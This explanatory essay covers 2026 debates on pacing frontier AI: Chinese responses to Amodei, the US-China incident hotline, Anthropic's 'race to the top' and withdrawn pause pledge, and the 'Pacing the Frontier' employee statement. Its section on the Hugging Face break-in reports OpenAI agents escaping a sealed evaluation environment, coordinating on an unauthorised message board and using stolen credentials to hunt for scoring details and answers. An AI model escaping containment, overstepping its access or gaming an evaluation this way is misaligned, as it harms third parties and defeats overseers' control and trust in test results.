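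Global Times compared Amodei's proposal to a campaign against *neijuan*, or "involution", a popular Chinese term for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. The Chinese government has campaigned against involution among electric carmakers. But the newspaper concluded that the resemblance disguised the proposal's real aim, which was to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. It argued that Amodei planned to widen the gap with technology restrictions before negotiating a joint slowdown, so that China couldn't use an American slowdown to overtake. It added that excluding such a large supplier of AI would defeat the purpose of pacing by raising the risk of losing control.

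The Foreign Ministry was milder. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported Guo saying on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He did not mention a Cold War in the quoted remarks, though TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributed both the fear-mongering and Cold War expressions to "Beijing". It is less clear what the Commerce Ministry said about the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry saw it as proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, mention only the ministry's response to a US government advisory about distillation, issued days before the essay.

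Three Chinese experts raised further objections in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations.

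The charge that Amodei wanted to hold China back is accurate. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, which corresponds to the last line of the table. That doesn't show his concern about safety was a pretext, since people can sincerely support a policy that also serves their company's interests. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) argues that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for American motives in balance sheets and polls, and often miss how deeply some Americans hold their convictions.

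Global Times also implied more American unity than there was. That same weekend, Trump rejected the calls to slow down, saying that the US was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing doesn't dismiss every warning about AI, either. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

Some Chinese engineers talk about an AI race as bluntly as any American. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek, published a blog post about why he kept working on systems that would soon match his own skills. In an employee's version of the prisoner's dilemma, he wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build them anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting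 the atomic bomb first. Zhang found that readers overwhelmingly supported Liu, and worried that the Chinese who knew the American AI community best were coming to see it as merely anti-Chinese.

### The September hotline

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after the essay. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which reporters called a hotline, and planned talks in November on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House referred to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council used "AI incidents". Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that Xi had said AI must develop under human control.

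The hotline could be useful if one country's AI system malfunctions and the other has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China had warned about such a misunderstanding. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower measures, including a channel for incidents. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but said China's one-page statement gave few details.

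Some Americans hoped for more than a hotline. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wanted agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings thought treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation was a mistake. A hotline is easier to agree on because it doesn't require the United States to give up its lead or China to stop trying to overtake.

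Dialogue on AI between the United States and China may be hard to sustain. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

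## Anthropic's "race to the top"

The commentators in Global Times accused Amodei of using safety to serve Anthropic's business. Amodei has argued since at least 2023 that competition between businesses can make AI safer, and he calls this a "race to the top". The phrase reverses the older "race to the bottom", in which competitors lower their standards to avoid falling behind. American lawyers used both phrases in a long argument about company law.

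### Managers, shareholders and Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs its managers' duties to shareholders. In the 19th century, states commonly limited the size of companies. New York at first capped some businesses at $100,000 in capital. New Jersey and then Delaware relaxed their rules and collected fees from the companies that moved there, and other states loosened theirs to keep up. Justice Louis Brandeis described this as a race of "laxity" in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933).

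William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived the complaint in 1974. States want the taxes companies pay for incorporating, and managers choose where to incorporate, so Cary concluded that states would give managers more and more freedom at shareholders' expense, in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also need investors. If Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would have a reason to incorporate elsewhere.

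Legal scholars came to call Winter's position the "race to the top", although Ahdieh (2009) points out in *Trapped in a Metaphor* that Winter did not use the phrase in his original reply and soon backed away from it when he did. Ahdieh thinks the metaphor misled a generation of scholars by merging two competitions, one among states for companies and the other among managers for investors' money. He argues that if shareholders are treated well, it is because of the competition among managers.

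Amodei's version also needs AI companies to compete for people who value safety and can tell which companies take it seriously, so that the companies have a reason to be careful. Otherwise they would compete only to build the best model, which would encourage them to cut corners.

### Recruits who explain themselves

Amodei used the phrase "race to the top" at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. He wanted companies and countries to build on each other's ideas for safety policies, according to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. A year later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described the aim as pushing other companies "to do the right thing by setting an example".

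In the race to the top, Anthropic succeeds when its rivals catch up with its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Amodei (2026) corrected the common misunderstanding that careful companies should hurry to finish a safe AI before careless ones finish a dangerous one. The misreading is understandable, since Anthropic's case for an American lead over China does depend on being first.

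The process starts when Anthropic adopts a practice, which Amodei calls X, and becomes known for it. Some researchers choose to work at Anthropic because of X. Amodei says he asks each of them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few do, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it happens through many decisions that nobody coordinates.

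When rivals adopt one of Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic no longer stands out to recruits for it and has to find something new. Amodei welcomes this because the aim is for companies to keep outdoing each other on safety.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which speed scored higher whatever the rival did, shows when this could work. Suppose the more cautious developer also attracts recruits and customers worth 1.5 points, which the faster one loses. Against a cautious rival, speed then scores 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from caution. Against a fast rival, caution scores 2.5 instead of 1, more than the 2 from speed. Both developers therefore choose caution. If the recruits and customers are worth only half a point, speed still scores higher in both cases. Competition for staff can thus spread a safety practice if a developer gains more from the people the practice attracts than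 it loses by adopting it.

It also matters what recruits can see. They can read a company's published work, but can't easily check from outside whether it tests its models properly or protects them from theft. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, likes the recruiting method on the whole. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says candidates may praise X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and worries that other companies could get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

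### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic had a team working on it from its early days and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for several years. Amodei told Lex Fridman that other companies then started their own teams, some because the research inspired them and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. No government required any of this, so the example fits his theory well. But Chris Olah, who leads the work at Anthropic, had already done similar research at Google and OpenAI, so some of the other companies' interest may not have come from Anthropic. The explanation of their motives also comes from Amodei himself.

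A better documented case is the published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei cited the frameworks as proof that Anthropic could set an example, but also said that it sometimes followed its rivals.

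Anthropic did not invent the idea, which Amodei credited in his 2023 remarks to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Governments were also pressing for something similar. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* describes White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the British summit, all within a few months of the first frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework days before another summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish theirs before the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* welcomed commitments from "over 16" companies. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that some of the resemblance between the frameworks may come from large companies responding separately to the same pressure from regulators, which makes the race to the top hard to disprove.

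If recruiting were the main cause, the companies competing hardest for the same researchers should have moved first, whatever governments were doing. If governments were the main cause, frameworks should have appeared around summits and legal deadlines. OpenAI's response came three months after Anthropic's policy and one month after the British summit, so it fits both explanations. The later frameworks fit the government explanation better. Many of their publishers also did not compete closely with Anthropic for research staff.

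Corporate lawyers have had a similar dispute. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware faces more competitive pressure from the federal government, which can take an issue away from the states, than from other states. An AI company that publishes a safety framework may likewise be hoping to avoid a stricter law.

But Anthropic's example could also have worked through governments. Legislators can more easily require what a large company already does. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI models all require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. Amodei had told the British summit that Anthropic's policy was meant as a "prototype" for regulation. On the evidence so far, Anthropic probably shaped the frameworks and helped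 them spread early on, while governments got most of the industry to adopt them.

The same two explanations could account for a newer case. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations about a month after Anthropic described its arrangement with the first evaluator. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also called for similar steps across the industry. Companies' hiring records might help distinguish the two explanations if they showed how many candidates had turned OpenAI down and cited outside evaluation as the reason.

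### Leading by going faster

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in his strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". A release that attracts recruits to Anthropic also shows its rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 showed DeepSeek.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2022 Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it was unsure whether it wanted to "kick off a race". In the meantime, OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially, and it could hardly have set an example, since few people outside the company knew about it. But if Anthropic had announced that it was holding back a powerful chatbot, rivals would have learnt that such a chatbot could be built.

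In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says a company can still run the race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. If second place worked nearly as well, Anthropic could stay there and avoid most of the harm of speeding up the field. Dubach argues instead that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. This seems doubtful, since a company losing both staff and customers to Anthropic has more reason to ask why. It might conclude, though, that they left for a better model rather than for better safety.

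Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. That might be worthwhile if the top were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz sees even less reason for a company to lead if, as Amodei admits, it can pull the others up from second place.

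The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose the industry would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if Anthropic did not exist. If rivals copy Anthropic's practices and this cuts the risk to 10%, while the extra haste Anthropic causes adds four percentage points, the total is 14% and Anthropic has made the world safer. If the practices cut the risk only to 18%, the same four points raise it to 22%, and the world would have been better off without the company. Nobody knows the real numbers. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and that several other companies would build powerful AI anyway, which would keep the added haste small too. Mowshowitz disputes the first belief. He thinks good engineering and moderate caution work for most problems with today's systems, but not for superintelligence.

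Amodei also points to times when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this but says it doesn't always.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Leading by example is hardest when the practice means giving up the lead, and Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained such a practice. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model reached a certain level of danger, Anthropic would not release it or train more powerful ones until the matching safeguards were in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran safeguards.

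The first version of the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025, which may show that companies copy each other's exceptions as well as their promises.

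On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explained that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. A Bloomberg report published in The Star, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), called the revision one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry.

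Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also expected to need some protections that no single company could put in place. RAND had found that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible". US federal policy had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic no longer expected regulation to arrive in time.

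Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could have triggered a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and made three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of those commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that could do the work of a top research team in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security.

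| Situation | What Anthropic promised | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' protection | Yes, until it has caught up |
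| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The third commitment puts the race to the top in writing, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to adopt it. But Anthropic made no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second commitment also fails if a single competitor refuses to take precautions. If every company adopted only that commitment, they might all be careful or all wait for someone else to start.

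Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise it, though he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders felt Anthropic had broken its word, and he asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund, who had also reacted badly at first, came to think that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

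Anthropic's argument for the change assumes that its rivals would not slow down if it did. In the models by Gan and by the Chicago economists, rivals do slow down, though only partly in Gan's. A pause might also have influenced governments. Williams and Freund thought it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, because it would have cost the company so much. Governments can much more easily ignore a report that the risks are too high if the company releases the model anyway. Since Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause, nobody learnt whether others would have followed.

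The policy's history shows that published frameworks spread more easily than commitments to stop. Within two and a half years, most leading developers had published a framework, which requires little sacrifice and may please recruits, customers and governments. Over the same period, Anthropic did not gain enough confidence in its rivals to keep its own promise to stop. An advantage in recruiting could hardly make up for a long pause, because many recruits want to work on the most advanced models and would have less reason to join a company that had fallen behind.

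Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Williams and Freund had argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In November Amodei proposed a federal law with a speed limit on AI development, and said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

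## "Pacing the Frontier": the employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,100 other people at AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", four months before he proposed a speed limit. They asked the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs one. By September, "pacing" had become the usual American term for deliberately restraining AI.

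### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation from a test environment it thought it had sealed off. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the agents got onto the internet through an unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the evaluation's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than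 to steal answers.

Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta who signed the statement, called the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign". But the statement doesn't mention the break-in, and the signatories' main worry predated it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

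### The request

*Pacing the Frontier* is only about 150 words long. The employees who signed it write that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve security and oversight. But they describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together.

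The employees end with a one-sentence request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to ...". "Automated AI development" means AI systems building better AI systems, so the request doesn't cover products that companies make with existing models.

The proposal is also several steps away from a slowdown. The government would support an effort to produce tools that somebody might later decide to use. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, signed although she considers pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. She argued that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

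Some news reports missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said the employees had urged the government to slow AI down.

### Who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The leading signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later.

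The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count rose to 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison noted it on his blog. It later reached 1,386. In a copy of the list saved on the first day, 533 signatories were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

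These are small fractions of the companies' workforces. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The low percentages don't show that the other employees disagreed, since many may not have seen the statement before it came out. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) supports the statement, but its writer was on holiday while it was circulating.

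The phrase "employees' statement" also suggests more conflict with management than there was. Amodei runs one of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

### From "pause" to "pace"

The best-known earlier attempt to slow AI was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

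*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that no leading laboratory stopped, no government imposed a moratorium, and developers built much more powerful models. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, four months after the letter. The letter made slowing AI down a subject of public debate, but each competitor it asked to pause had reason to leave that to the others.

It also set a date for stopping without specifying what danger would justify a stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, noted that the early calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts could therefore accept a pause in principle but reject an immediate one.

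"Pacing the Frontier" avoided these problems by asking a government instead of the laboratories, and by asking for preparations that could begin without anyone stopping work. It also replaced "pause" with "pace". Anyone who supports a pause has to say that AI development should stop, but a person can support pacing without saying what the speed should be or when it should apply.

Mowshowitz considered the word "pacing" one of the statement's cleverest moves, because it let people sign who would have refused to endorse a pause. Amodei is an example. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) quoted him as still calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But the word doesn't specify whether to speed up or slow down, and the Pentagon was using the same verb to mean keeping up with China.

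"Pacing" soon came to mean slowing down. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* on his blog, defined it as intentionally slowing AI development.

### Brakes and rocket engines

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. He said that to pause is to "step on the brakes", while to pace is to not attach a giant rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least unless the driver can turn it off. He added that nobody should disable the brakes either.

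Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes both Eth and Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst. Hammond expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, improvements that used to take three to six months will arrive at least every 24 hours. Progress would then be roughly 90 to 180 times as fast, a range that includes the speedup of about 150 times that Eth's rocket gives the car.

People can support a slowdown and still want AI to progress faster than it does now. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". Suppose automation would make progress 150 times as fast as it is now, and governments held it to five times. Progress would be one-thirtieth as fast as it could be, but AI would still improve as much in one year as it now does in five.

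Other signatories wanted something closer to braking. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include "a near-future negotiated slowdown". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to slow the race to survive.

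Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and wanted only the option to slow down. Grace Atwood, another Anthropic employee, used "slow down" to mean moving effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace.

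They disagreed about the danger too. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for.

The signatories all wanted the world to be able to control the speed of automated AI research, but they hadn't agreed on what that speed should be. Some would oppose a slowdown that others consider necessary for survival.

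### Tools that do not exist yet

In Eth's metaphor, a single driver can choose to leave the rocket off. The signatories' situation is more like several cars, with each driver expecting the others to use their rockets. They propose that governments, rather than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set the pace of frontier AI development through an international arrangement, using tools that nobody has built.

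The signatories don't list those tools, but it is fairly clear that governments would have to measure how fast AI is improving, including models that companies use only internally. They would also need a way to catch and penalize a company or country that secretly went faster. And they would have to agree on what evidence justified slowing down and how to end the restriction.

The US government could already hold back some models in 2026. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected releases, but a company that can't release a model may still use it internally to build the next one, which worried the signatories most. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced AI out of public view and reserve it for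 a few people.

Signatories also differed about who should act first. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted decisions about the pace to go through democratic processes, which he thought would require companies to disclose much more about their internal systems. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The laboratories might still need the government's permission, because competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Hammond suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect companies from antitrust claims over agreements the government has approved.

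The employees had asked the US government to act, but Trump rejected calls in September to slow down. His administration did agree with China on a communication channel for AI incidents.

### Could the companies simply stop?

Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg in August, asking them to pause AI development immediately. He pointed out that the companies' own scientists had warned of losing control while the companies were "still racing ahead". He also reminded them that each company had promised to stop in certain circumstances. (Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February.)

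Anthropic had already said in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that was missing. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes this second-hand in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected that reasoning. He denied that the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that AI had become so dangerous that nobody at a frontier laboratory could rationally keep making it more capable. He added that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Irving's view fits the earlier example in which the risk of losing control makes caution the better choice even against a fast rival. He may be wrong about the size of the risk. Mowshowitz thought he was, but was less confident of this than he had been two weeks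 before.

A company can slow down and also ask for common rules. By September Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work in late summer and autumn, but these stops were short and don't show that a company would give up its place at the front.

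### Whom would the rules protect?

Critics also accused the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Small companies find compliance harder to afford, and a limit on how fast AI may advance could stop newcomers from catching up. Others thought the companies were advertising their products by describing them as dangerously powerful.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the statement, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it was frightening to think that the signatories meant what they wrote.

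His testimony is good evidence about motives, and several signatories shared the critics' concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called himself "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. But sincere people can support rules that help their employers. Whether these rules would protect incumbents depends on how governments write them. A limit on automated AI research would mostly restrict the few companies able to do it, at least until smaller ones caught up. Expensive tests for every model would burden small companies more than large ones.

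Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf says that outside monitors like those Amodei wants work in banking only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was criticising Amodei's essay, but his argument fits the July statement rather well because its signatories wanted a government to take charge.

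### China

Another complaint was that the statement ignored China. It doesn't name the country, but its signatories asked for an international effort because they saw pressure on countries as well as companies. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought American laboratories could coordinate and considered an arms race with China the far bigger threat.

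O'Callahan, who says he generally despises the Chinese Communist Party, argued that it has as much interest as anyone in keeping AI under control. Each side would have to verify that the other was complying. He thought this would be easier for Americans, since the leading Chinese companies release their models openly and everyone would notice if they stopped.

He is right that a company can't secretly stop publishing, but its open releases don't show whether it has kept a stronger model for its own research. Beijing's interest in safety also doesn't guarantee that it will accept American terms. When Amodei combined pacing with tighter chip controls in September, Chinese state media treated his proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

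### Too vague?

Nolan called the statement's wording "slightly vague". Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed it but said people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, was the harshest critic. He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks", arguing that an ordinary reader would think of models breaking into websites, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

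Mowshowitz, who shares many of Soares's fears, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile. He argued that fewer people would have signed a stronger statement, and that the number of important signatures made people pay attention. Schulman said he had signed because the statement helped to create "common knowledge". In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Someone who privately favours slowing down may do nothing because they think they are alone, and a public list of signatories can show them that others agree.

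A list of signatories can create common knowledge only of what they signed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once everyone saw that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". The signatories had not said that, and Hadfield and Moore would not have agreed with it as worded.

Later proposals were more detailed. Larsen and Dean (2026), for example, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies move computing power away from research on new capabilities. More than a thousand employees of competing companies would hardly have signed a particular formula in July, and the statement's vague wording postponed the argument over method. In the autumn, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to pace AI, let alone get all the frontier developers to agree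 on a method.

### An argument for people who want to go fast

Most arguments for pacing appeal to people who are worried about AI, but Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that people who want AI to advance as quickly as possible should also want it paced. "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", he writes, adapting a saying popular with American soldiers. The original saying means that someone who rushes a difficult task fumbles it and finishes later than someone who works steadily.

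An example with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose one developer advances ten points a month, but after every six months of work an accident forces it to stop for two months. After two years it has gained 180 points. A steadier developer that gains eight points a month and has no accidents reaches 192. But if each stop lasts only one month, the faster developer reaches 210 and the steadier one finishes behind. The case for pacing therefore depends on how much delay accidents cause and on whether going slower prevents them.

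Some evidence suggests that accidents set companies back. The Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. The effects can also spread beyond the company responsible. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for decades, although high costs had already reduced orders. An AI disaster might similarly lead voters to demand much stricter limits than those accelerationists now oppose.

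A company may still prefer to rush if it cares more about being first than about how far AI has advanced in two years. Rao's argument also supports only as much slowing as later progress would make up for. Lifland, who wants a pause, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks from AI very small, and someone who mainly wants fast progress would have little reason to wait that long.

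## The safety car comparison and OpenAI's pauses of 2026

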